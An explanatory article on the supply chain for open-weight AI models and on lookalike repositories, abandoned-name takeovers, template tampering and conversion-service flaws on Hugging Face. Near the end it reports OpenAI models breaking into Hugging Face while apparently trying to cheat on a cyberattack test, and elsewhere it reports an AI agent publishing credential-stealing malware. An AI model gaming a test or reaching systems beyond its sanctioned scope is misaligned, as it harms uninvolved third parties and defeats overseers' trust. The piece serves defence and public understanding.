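# Can you trust a downloaded open-weight model? Hubs, repackaged builds and the apps that run them

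## How does an open-weight model get from its developer to your computer?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are well-known families. People run these models on their own machines to keep conversations private, work offline, or avoid paying per question. "Open" often refers to little more than the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an analysis of sixteen notable releases, none of which came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI, so outsiders cannot fully reconstruct what those models learned from.

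An open-weight model usually reaches your computer through people other than its developer. In a typical download, a website hosts the model, a volunteer compresses it, a program runs it and an app adds a chat window. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3-8B, a model with roughly 8 billion weights, in April 2025. By the time that model answers a question on a laptop, Alibaba and four others have had the chance to change something.

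| Link | Who controls it | What that party can change |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer, here Alibaba | The weights, settings, chat template, licence and description |
| Model hub | The company that runs the site, such as Hugging Face | What the site hosts and removes, what a page displays, which file a download delivers |
| Repackaged build | Whoever uploads it, often a volunteer | Everything inside the file, plus its name and description |
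| Runtime | The maintainers of the program, such as the llama.cpp team | How the program reads the file and computes answers |
| Wrapper app | The app's publisher | Which builds the app offers, what extra instructions it gives the model, whether the model runs on the device at all |

### What the developer publishes

Alibaba puts Qwen3-8B on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The model has its own page there, called a repository. The largest files in the repository hold the weights. It also contains a settings file that describes the model's architecture, a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model processes, and a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Some repositories also include program code. The uploader writes a description, called the model card, which is supposed to describe the model's limits and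 biases.

Every repository keeps versions and a history of changes, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. An uploader can therefore replace a file without changing its name, and people who download it later get a different file from those who downloaded it earlier. The history records the change, but an app that fetches the newest version gives its user no particular reason to check the history.

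Developers can store the weights in several formats, some safer than others. Pickle, the oldest of the common ones, is a general-purpose Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and those instructions can run other code, so opening a malicious file can compromise a computer. A safetensors file contains only a short header, which lists each block of numbers with its shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading it doesn't run any code from the file. The settings, tokenizer and chat template are in separate files.

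GGUF, the usual format for running a model at home, packs all of this into one file. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Ariel Fogel (2025) of the security company Pillar calls GGUF the ".exe" of the AI world, after the Windows program file. The comparison captures the format's convenience but overstates the danger, because a GGUF file contains no program for the computer to launch. It does contain the chat template, which the runtime processes on every turn of a conversation, so someone who edits the template can change the text the model receives without changing its weights.

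None of the formats protects against bad weights. Someone can retrain a model to misbehave and save it as a safetensors file that contains no malicious code.

### Why people download somebody else's copy

The main reason is size. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A byte is 8 bits, so for an 8-billion-parameter model the sum is

8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes.

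A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory cannot hold that, because the operating system and the conversation need room too. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits comfortably.

A volunteer gets from the first figure to the second by quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. Four bits can express only sixteen values, so the conversion program works in small blocks. One of the simpler schemes in llama.cpp takes 32 weights at a time, finds the one furthest from zero, and sets a step size so that the sixteen values span the block. If that weight is −0.8, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 rounds to two steps, which the runtime later reads back as 0.2. The missing 0.034 can't be recovered from the compressed file. Each block also needs a 16-bit step size, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to about 4.5 gigabytes. That is a reduction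 of about 72 percent, within the range of 50 to 75 percent that Fogel gives for quantized models.

Alibaba does this work itself for some models, but the volunteers do far more of it. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own mid-year figures, the site held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published 54. The number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464 percent in seven months, while the number built for Transformers, Hugging Face's own software library, grew by 16 percent.

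Some of these volunteers have become major publishers. Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized builds and builds ready for further training, is the hub's third-largest source of derivative models, after Qwen and Google, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. In its spring report on the hub, Hugging Face (2026) put independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads at 39 percent in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022. It concluded that people who quantize and redistribute models now shape much of what ordinary users can run.

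Choosing among the copies is not simple either. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 GGUF builds of that model, published by seven uploaders. The test ran about 250,000 tokens (pieces of text) of code, chat and documents through each build and measured how far its predictions drifted from those of the 16-bit original. All 87 had a legitimate reason to differ from Alibaba's files and from each other. A test like this can find a clumsy conversion, but it is much less suited to finding a deliberate change that shows only in rare circumstances, because a few odd answers would barely change the average.

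The llama.cpp team publishes a copy of Qwen3-8B, listed with other sizes of the same family in ggml-org's *Qwen 3* collection. The team did the conversion itself, so anyone who downloads this copy relies on the team having started from the right weights and added nothing. Alibaba's Qwen team also publishes a GGUF build of the model, and people who download that one don't have to rely on an outside converter.

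### The runtime and the app

A file of weights needs a runtime, the program that loads it, applies the chat template, does the arithmetic and produces text. The best-known runtime for home use is llama.cpp, which the programmer Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023. *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026) reproduces llama.cpp's first description, which gives the goal as running a model with 4-bit quantization on a MacBook and describes the program as "hacked in an evening". Hugging Face now calls llama.cpp the fundamental building block for running models locally.

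The app's maintainers have a power that the uploader of a single build lacks, because their code handles every model a person runs. They can also cause harm by accident, since a bug in the code that reads model files can let a malformed file take control of the app, even when the file format has no place for executable code.

The wrapper app sits on top of the runtime, and it is the only link in the chain that many users see. LM Studio, Ollama and Jan are examples, and Hugging Face lets visitors filter its models by which of these apps can run them. The hub page often also explains how to load a model into an app. The page for Unsloth's *Qwen3 32B GGUF* gives instructions for several programs, all of which use Unsloth's model address and don't mention Alibaba's own repository. Someone who follows them gets a model with Qwen in its name and, in practice, has chosen to trust Unsloth.

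How much of this users see depends on the app. Fogel reported in 2025 that LM Studio automatically loaded the chat template inside a downloaded file and did not show it on the screen where users pick a model. When Pillar raised this in June of that year, LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones. That rule is defensible for developers who know what a template is, but the selection screen gives other users no way to do the review.

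Some wrapper apps keep the model on a server and send only its answers to the user's device. The user then has no file to check and has to trust the publisher about which model is running.

### How large the hubs are, and who owns them

Hugging Face is by far the most visible channel. More than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The AI Wire summarised mid-year figures in which 1.5 percent of repositories (about 44,000) account for 99.2 percent of downloads, while 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Many people therefore depend on a small set of repositories, and hardly anyone has examined the millions of others.

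Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Models with fewer than a billion parameters, too small for most chat use, account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and one small model that helps software search text was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. A high count does not show that anyone has inspected the file, although Fogel observes that users of GGUF builds tend to treat popularity as a sign of safety.

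The counts also cover only Hugging Face's own site. Ollama is an app, but it also runs its own library, which Fogel describes as curated but still community-driven. Many companies keep private collections, often filled with models that an employee copied from a public hub. Alibaba has a hub named ModelScope. According to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, whereas Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion this year. The two numbers may not cover the same period or the same channels, so the difference between them doesn't measure ModelScope's size.

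In February 2026 Gerganov and the llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face. Hugging Face promised in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) that the team would keep full control of the project's technical direction and that the code would stay open source. The company also wants to make moving a new model into llama.cpp almost "single-click". If that works, developers will have less reason to leave conversion to volunteers, though the plan doesn't require them to take it over.

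In September 2026 Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It already held a minority stake from a 2023 funding round, according to *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (Hajdari, 2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, pledged that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face had not closed as of December 4, 2026. The companies still needed regulators' approval and were aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

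Apart from those questions about competition, the security of downloads would be affected because Nvidia would hold three of the five links. It has published more than 500 models on the hub, and it would own the hub and employ the people who maintain the leading home runtime. A single owner could turn on a safety check in the hub and the runtime at the same time, which separate organisations find hard to coordinate. But a mistake or break-in at that owner would also have wider effects.

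### Four questions inside "can I trust it?"

Someone who asks whether a downloaded model is trustworthy may mean any of four things, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

Integrity means that the files are unaltered. The usual way to check this is with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash of a download matches the one its publisher posted, the files are identical. This check doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, who can upload a sabotaged build and post its correct hash.

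Authenticity concerns who published the files. An account name on a hub is some evidence, but an attacker could guess or steal the account's password, or use a misspelled name that readers mistake for the real one. A signature is stronger evidence because it is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or account approved exactly these files.

Provenance is what the files were made from and how. For a GGUF build of Qwen3-8B, that means which version of Alibaba's weights the volunteer started with, which tools and settings they used to convert it, and whether anyone retrained the model along the way. Quantization changes the weights, so even an honest volunteer's build cannot have the same hash as Alibaba's originals. An integrity check can show that the user received the file the volunteer uploaded, but not that the volunteer made it from Alibaba's weights.

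The last question is whether the model is safe to use, and passing the first three checks does not answer it. A developer can publish a seriously flawed model, sign it and document every step, and an anonymous, unsigned build may be a faithful copy of a good model. The first three checks can help a user work out whose test results apply, because other people's findings carry over if they examined the same file.

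### Three kinds of evidence

Public accounts of AI security often group very different events under the same alarming headline. It helps to sort the events by what someone did and to whom.

An attack in the wild targets people or organisations that have not agreed to a test. The AI Wire's summary includes one on Hugging Face, which the company described as a sustained intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Cases like this prove that an attacker had both the means and the will, but a break-in at a hub's operator does not prove that anyone altered a model the hub hosts.

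A reported flaw is a weakness that researchers found in a real product and described to its maker or the public. It shows that an attack was possible until the flaw was fixed, but not that anyone carried one out. Makers sometimes dispute that the flaw exists. In 2025, for example, Hugging Face told Pillar that a problem with how its pages display chat templates did not count as a vulnerability.

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers build the attack themselves and try it under conditions they control, as Pillar did when it altered the template of a Microsoft model. This shows that a technique can work, but not how often it would work against ordinary users or whether any criminal would prefer it to something easier. Uploading a harmless file to a public hub to see whether its scanners react is still a demonstration, even though strangers could have downloaded the file.

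## How do fake models pass for genuine ones on a hub?

A model's name on Hugging Face combines the account that published it with the title that account gave it, as in openai/privacy-filter. Only OpenAI can publish under openai, but any account can publish a model titled privacy-filter. So someone who sets up a lookalike repository, meaning one whose name or description imitates a genuine one, can copy the title exactly and only has to invent a plausible account name.

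A plausible first part for a model's name is easy to get. According to *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on lookalike names in software registries, anyone can claim an unregistered name on the major registries, including Hugging Face. Creating an organisation account there starts with a web form (Hugging Face, *Managing organizations*). Security researchers at Unit 42 have shown that attackers can sometimes take over a genuine name too, but the fakes described below did not rely on this.

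### The fake Privacy Filter

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal details in text. Fifteen days later, a model named privacy-filter was near the top of Hugging Face's trending list, but an account named Open-OSS had published it. The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it that day. The fullest account of the attack is HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

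The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The one difference was that it told visitors to download the whole repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output to look like a model starting up. In the background, it fetched a command from a public website, and that command started installing a program that steals passwords. The background step failed silently on Macs and Linux machines, so the attack worked only on Windows.

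The program collected saved passwords and session cookies from web browsers. A session cookie keeps someone logged in to a site, so a thief who has one may get into the account without a password or a code from the owner's phone. The program also searched for Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and saved logins for file servers, and it took screenshots. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, to wipe it rather than try to clean it, and not to log in to any account from it before then.

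The attack depended on people running a script because a page told them to, an instruction that plenty of honest software projects also give. A safer file format would not have helped, because nobody had to open the weights for the attack to work. The repository's version history would not have helped much either, because the attacker could change what the script did by changing the command on the outside website, without editing the repository.

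HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, which fetched its command from the same place. One account, anthfu, had uploaded all six on April 24, thirteen days before HiddenLayer's warning. Their names included those of well-known model families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, and five of the six also had the label GGUF. That label made them look like the volunteer conversions that home users download every day, which normally come from unfamiliar accounts.

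Hugging Face confirmed that the fake Privacy Filter broke its terms of service and removed it. It is less clear who was behind the attack. One of the web addresses used in it had also served a program that contacted a server from an earlier campaign, in which someone planted a malicious package in a public collection of JavaScript code. Security researchers attribute the malware in that earlier campaign to a Chinese hacking group, Silver Fox (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer said only that the two campaigns were possibly linked, which seems right, since criminals can share or rent the same servers.

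### Why 244,000 downloads are not 244,000 victims

Before Hugging Face cut off access, the fake reached first place on its trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

There is strong evidence that the likes were fake. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed anthfu, which links them to the other six fakes.

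The evidence that the downloads were fake is more indirect, because the public sees only a total, not a list of who downloaded. But nearly four downloads a second for 18 hours is hard to believe for an unofficial copy of a two-week-old model. By comparison, *TypoSmart* cites research in which a single lookalike software package drew hundreds of downloads. Whoever arranged the fake likes also had good reason to fake downloads.

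Download counts on Hugging Face are not hard to inflate. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files in each repository, by default a small settings file, rather than completed downloads. Requests for information about the file count too, even though they don't transfer it. A program can therefore raise the count without fetching any weights. In GGUF repositories, every GGUF file counts, so a person who copies a repository with ten builds in it adds ten downloads.

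Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more cautiously than model downloads. If one internet address fetches several files from a dataset within five minutes, the hub records a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. The rules for models include no such grouping, and grouping would only slow down an attacker with many addresses.

Download totals are unreliable for genuine models too. In June 2026 a user who tracked download counts reported on Hugging Face's forum that several all-time totals were shrinking, which a running total should never do (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). Qwen3.5-4B's total fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, a drop about seven times the fake Privacy Filter's entire count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost about a tenth of its total. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue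 and was working on it.

Even if all 244,000 downloads were real, a person still had to run the script on a Windows computer, without security software stopping it, to become a victim. The counter can't record any of those steps. There could also be more victims than downloads, because a company can download a file once and copy it to many machines. HiddenLayer gave no number of victims, and nobody can work one out from the figures on the page.

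Headlines tend to count every download as a victim. For example, Düzgün (2026) reported on five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, under the title *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

### What popularity can tell a visitor

Because the counts are so easy to inflate, checking several of them against each other may seem sensible. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a paper on choosing between language models, warns that people like models for many reasons and recommends weighing likes and downloads together with trends and test scores.

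That is reasonable advice for someone choosing between genuine models, because likes and downloads measure different things. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared the two across 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both put the models in the same order. A model may therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other.

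Cross-checking a model's numbers works badly against an impostor, because the same person can inflate them all at once. On the fake Privacy Filter's page, downloads, likes and trending rank all agreed, so comparing them would have made a careful visitor more confident. Looking up OpenAI's published test scores would not have helped either, because those belong to the genuine model.

The trending list probably did the most damage. In June 2026, Hugging Face showed its list of models sorted by "Trending", so people see whatever ranks first without searching for it. It is unclear how the hub computes the ranking. In the company's forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user replied that the formula was probably not public. If it counts recent likes and downloads, as seems likely, then bought or automated activity moves a fake up the list, where real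 visitors find it and their downloads move it up further.

### Fake test models that mined cryptocurrency

Five months later, another campaign showed that fakes can imitate older models as well as famous new releases. The campaign began in September 2026, and its fakes posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an older Alibaba model. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven Hugging Face accounts. Antipov (2026) summarised the company's findings for a Russian security news site in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

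The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, the expensive chips that do most AI computation. These servers are also good at mining cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by doing large amounts of calculation. The most popular fake contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a mining program, disguised it as a normal part of the operating system and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

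Some genuine models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user turns on a setting. Anyone who turned it on for one of the fakes ran the attacker's script before any weights loaded, so the attacker didn't need to exploit any flaw. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag the most popular fake.

By October 28 that fake had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security warned that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server, but it also found evidence that some servers ran the script. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency named Pearl. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Neither observation shows how many servers were infected in total. No comparable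 evidence of victims is public for the fake Privacy Filter.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave of fakes through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account by mistake. Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, took down the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still online. Pluto Security thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and is after money, based on comments in the code, the location of the servers and the hours of activity, but it has not identified anyone.

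Fakes are also becoming easier to make. On November 24, 2026, the software security company JFrog caught an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, publishing malware on Hugging Face under the name "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". The name suggests an adjusted copy of one of Meta's small models, but the files held a program that steals login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had created it and published the agent's own access key and database password. Five hours later the account was back under a new name with another fake, which had no weights in it, and the hub showed no warning.

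Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim. It was intended as an attack in the wild, since the agent published to a site that strangers use, but as far as anyone knows it stole only from its own operator. One clumsy case is not enough to tell how often agents do this, but it shows that the person behind a fake no longer has to write the page or the code.

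### How common are lookalike names?

In 2024 Protect AI, which makes a scanner for models, examined more than 500,000 models on Hugging Face. In *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, the company reported accounts that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of the accounts hosted models with malicious code. Individual cases like these are a poor guide to how many fakes exist, because they come to light when somebody happens to look, and security companies have products to sell and choose which cases to publicise.

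One of the accounts was facebook-llama. Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes its Llama models as meta-llama, so a casual visitor would arguably find the fake name more natural. Code in that account contacted an outside website whenever someone loaded the model. This could have been preparation for an attack, or an experiment to see who would fall for the name. A file in another account, which used the name of the retail group Alshaya, was more plainly hostile. When loaded, it sent the user's system settings, which can include access keys, to an outside server.

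Researchers at Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology tried to count lookalikes properly, and presented their work at a software conference in Trondheim in June 2025. They compared the names of more than a million models with those of the 100 most downloaded, and the names of datasets with those of the top 100 trending ones. They also looked for imitations among the hub's organisations. They then assessed how many of the lookalikes showed signs of bad intent.

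| | Examined | Flagged as lookalikes | Share of those flagged that looked bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful features |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, judging by a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

For models, 10.4 percent of 1,574 is about 164, or roughly one in every 6,200 models on the hub at the time. For organisations, the same calculation gives 14 or 15. The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they are not comparable. A person can upload a fake version of a famous dataset to attract attention without putting anything harmful in it.

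About nine in ten of the flagged models showed no such features. Similar names are normal on a hub, since a volunteer who compresses Qwen3-8B will naturally put "Qwen3-8B" in the name. A rule that blocked every name close to a popular one would mostly block honest people, which makes it hard for Hugging Face to stop impostors when they upload.

The count could also miss imitations of new models, the kind of fake that did well in 2026. A two-week-old model may not yet be among the 100 most downloaded, so an imitation of it would not be counted as a lookalike. Fakes that the hub had already removed would not appear in a later survey either. And a rate per model does not give the risk per download. Someone who goes straight to a well-known repository will probably never meet a fake, but someone who picks the top trending model may get one if a fake is at the top of the list that day.

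### What an impostor can copy, and what the hub controls

The uploader writes some of the cues on a model's page and Hugging Face supplies others, but they look alike to a visitor. Hugging Face may also compute its cues from activity that an outsider can stage.

| Cue | Who sets it | What an impostor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The uploader | Copy it exactly |
| Account name | Whoever registers it first | Register something that sounds right |
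| Description | The uploader | Copy it, including links to the real developer |
| Likes | Anyone with an account | Create accounts in bulk, or pay someone who has them |
| Downloads | Hugging Face's counter | Send automated requests |
| Trending rank | Hugging Face's formula | Probably raise it with staged likes and downloads |
| Verified badge | Hugging Face | Not copy it; would have to qualify for one |

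The badge is the hardest of these to fake. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, as of April 2026, an organisation needs a verified domain name, such as openai.com, and a paid Team or Enterprise subscription to get it. The badge appears on the organisation's page once it requires administrators to approve new members whose email addresses match the domain. Without that requirement, anyone with a matching address could join unchecked.

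The badge is decent evidence of who runs an account. An impostor can't paste it into a description, and Open-OSS could not have earned one for openai.com without controlling that domain. In principle, someone could register a lookalike domain, verify it and pay for a subscription, but this costs money and leaves a payment trail, and the impostors in these cases managed without a badge. The badge is not evidence about the models themselves, because an organisation can earn it without anyone inspecting what it uploads.

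A missing badge means much less than a present one. The volunteers who make most compressed builds often have no company, no domain and no reason to pay for a business plan. Users who rejected every account without a badge would avoid Open-OSS, but they would also lose many of the builds that fit on their computers.

Protect AI pointed out in 2024 that visitors can easily overlook a missing verification badge, and that a program fetching a model by name had no way to tell whether the publisher was verified. The second problem may be more serious, since many people get their models through an app or a line of copied code and never open the model's page.

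Starting at the developer's own website and following its link to the hub is a better check than studying the hub page. An impostor can link to OpenAI from a fake page, as Open-OSS did, but can't add a link to the fake page on OpenAI's site without breaking into it. This check works well for original releases but is less useful for a volunteer's build, because the original developer usually has no reason to link to it.

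## Can a genuine name deliver the wrong model?

The fakes that imitated OpenAI and Qwen all had to use unfamiliar account names. An attacker can sometimes avoid this by taking over a name that people and programs already use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls one such method "model namespace reuse". When Unit 42 investigated, anyone could register the name of a Hugging Face account that its owner had deleted.

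### How an abandoned name changes hands

Unit 42 uses an invented company, DentalAI, to explain the problem. DentalAI publishes a model named toothfAIry that finds cavities in dental images, and other developers write the full name, DentalAI/toothfAIry, into their own software. Later DentalAI deletes its account, the model disappears, and software that tries to download it gets an error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a harmful model named toothfAIry. The software now downloads the attacker's model without an error, because it checks only the name.

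In that version, the error at least warns developers that something is wrong. They get no warning if DentalAI first transfers its models to another account, for instance because a competitor has bought the company. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working. If the staff then delete the old account, the redirect works until somebody else registers the name, after which the same requests return the newcomer's upload. SC Media notes that a transfer may arouse less suspicion because the model never goes offline.

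The redirect is sensible, since without it every transfer would break other people's software. The problem is that strangers can register a name that working software still uses. Hugging Face could prevent this by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts, which would leave slightly fewer names available.

### Where Unit 42 found abandoned names

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers run models on rented computers, and both their catalogues include models from Hugging Face. In each catalogue, Unit 42 found several models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, it registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing remote-access code, and started that model through the catalogue as a customer would. Both times it gained access to the environment running the model, then removed the code. On Google's service, that environment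 was an isolated container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, Unit 42 got the permissions of the customer's model service, which an attacker could use as a first step into the rest of the customer's account.

Google's catalogue put a green check mark beside these models. The mark meant Google had verified that the model would run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily think it meant the model was safe.

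| Where | What Unit 42 found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Several abandoned names, and a test takeover that worked | Google now scans every day for models whose owners have gone, and blocks them |
| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | Several abandoned names, and a test takeover that worked | Unit 42 told Microsoft but describes no specific fix |
| Kaggle, Google's data science site | Several abandoned names in a catalogue with thousands of Hugging Face models | Unit 42 describes no specific fix |
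| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of projects that used names anyone could register | Each project's maintainers have to correct their own code |

Google started its daily scans after Unit 42 contacted it in February 2025. The scans protect people who use Google's catalogue, but not people whose own software fetches models straight from Hugging Face. A scan for missing owners could also overlook a name that an attacker registers between two scans, because the account exists again by the second scan.

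Microsoft may also have reduced its exposure by keeping its own copies of models. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in July that Microsoft's service has a curated catalogue, refreshed weekly, with weights already stored in Azure. If someone takes over a name after Microsoft has copied the model, customers still get the earlier copy, at least until the next refresh. It isn't clear whether Unit 42's findings influenced this setup.

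Unit 42 also told Hugging Face about the problem, and after talking to all three companies it wrote that the risk still existed. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has since stopped releasing old names. Unit 42 carried out the takeovers itself as demonstrations on live services, and described no case of a criminal doing the same.

### Asking for one exact version

Developers can avoid most of this by pinning, which means specifying a particular version of a model as well as its name. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system for tracking changes to files that gives each saved version an ID calculated from its contents and history. The new owner of DentalAI can copy the old title and description but can't, in practice, make a different model with the same ID. Software that requests the old ID gets an error instead of the attacker's model. Someone who downloads a single GGUF file can get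 similar protection by comparing its hash with one they saved earlier.

Pinning has drawbacks. The software stops receiving updates, including useful ones, until someone reviews a newer version and changes the ID. If the developer pinned a bad version, the software will keep fetching it. If the owner deletes the model, the pinned version is gone too. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage that the organisation controls.

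A user who pins a version also still relies on Hugging Face's servers to send the right file. To remove that dependence, the user's computer has to calculate the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with a hash stored outside the hub. This adds little protection against someone who has taken over an abandoned name, but a lot against someone who has broken into the hub.

### The 2024 conversion service

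Hugging Face's own tools could also have put the wrong model under a genuine name. In early 2024 the company ran a service that converted models from a pickle-based format to safetensors. Anyone could submit any public model. An official bot, SFconvertbot, then proposed the converted file to the model's owner, who could accept or decline the change.

To convert a pickle file, this service had to open it, which exposed the service to any code hidden inside. On February 21, 2024, HiddenLayer warned in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that an attacker could have used this to steal the bot's access key and send proposals in its name to any repository on the site, or to make the service tamper with every model it converted. Owners would have had little reason to refuse a proposal that came from an official bot and promised to make their model safer.

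HiddenLayer ran a test model through the real service and confirmed that its code worked there. It tested lasting changes only on its own replica of the service, and it did not take the bot's key. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. The bot's proposal was the only one accepted for one Google image model, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but it left open whether someone had abused the service earlier.

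Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security review of the safetensors library, had identified the underlying weakness about a year before HiddenLayer's warning. It listed the library's conversion tool as open to malicious code. HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close or protect the service. It is not clear what Hugging Face then changed, and the finding does not show how conversion works today.

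### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were trying to cheat on the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, so for the company this was a real intrusion.

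The models were active from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. On July 11 they entered the systems that run the live site. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the models were its own.

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an analysis of both companies' disclosures, the models got into an internal database, several groups of servers and a small number of repositories holding Hugging Face's own source code. They gained permission to change things as well as read them. They also reached five customers' datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Hugging Face's defences blocked 84 attempts on its stores of passwords and keys, but the models still obtained one item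 containing 136 keys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are apps that users host on the site). The company had also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. In a later, more detailed report, it added that it had found no unauthorised code change that reached users and no bulk copying from the database.

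The careful wording of these statements matters. A company may find no evidence of tampering because nobody tampered with anything, or because its records don't cover the place where somebody did. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stated that no public models were tampered with, which is more than Hugging Face had claimed.

Tampering seems unlikely in this case. The models were trying to get answers to a test, and changing somebody's weights would not have helped. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation told Forlini that whenever the models issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation. But a criminal with the same access might have wanted to alter a popular model, so this case is a poor guide to what the next intruder would do.

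Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. A token lets a program act on behalf of an account, so anyone who steals one with upload permission can replace a model under its genuine name without breaking into the hub.

### Could outsiders confirm that nobody changed a model?

Several outside groups investigated the intrusion. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, whom its disclosure did not name. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its own understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study how the models had behaved. METR took no payment for the work.

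Inquiries like these can establish what the models did, which is useful indirect evidence. A more direct check would compare the files on the hub with copies or hashes made before July 11 and kept elsewhere. Developers should have their originals, and many companies keep copies of models they use. Hashes displayed on Hugging Face would not be enough, because an intruder who can replace a file may be able to replace its hash too.

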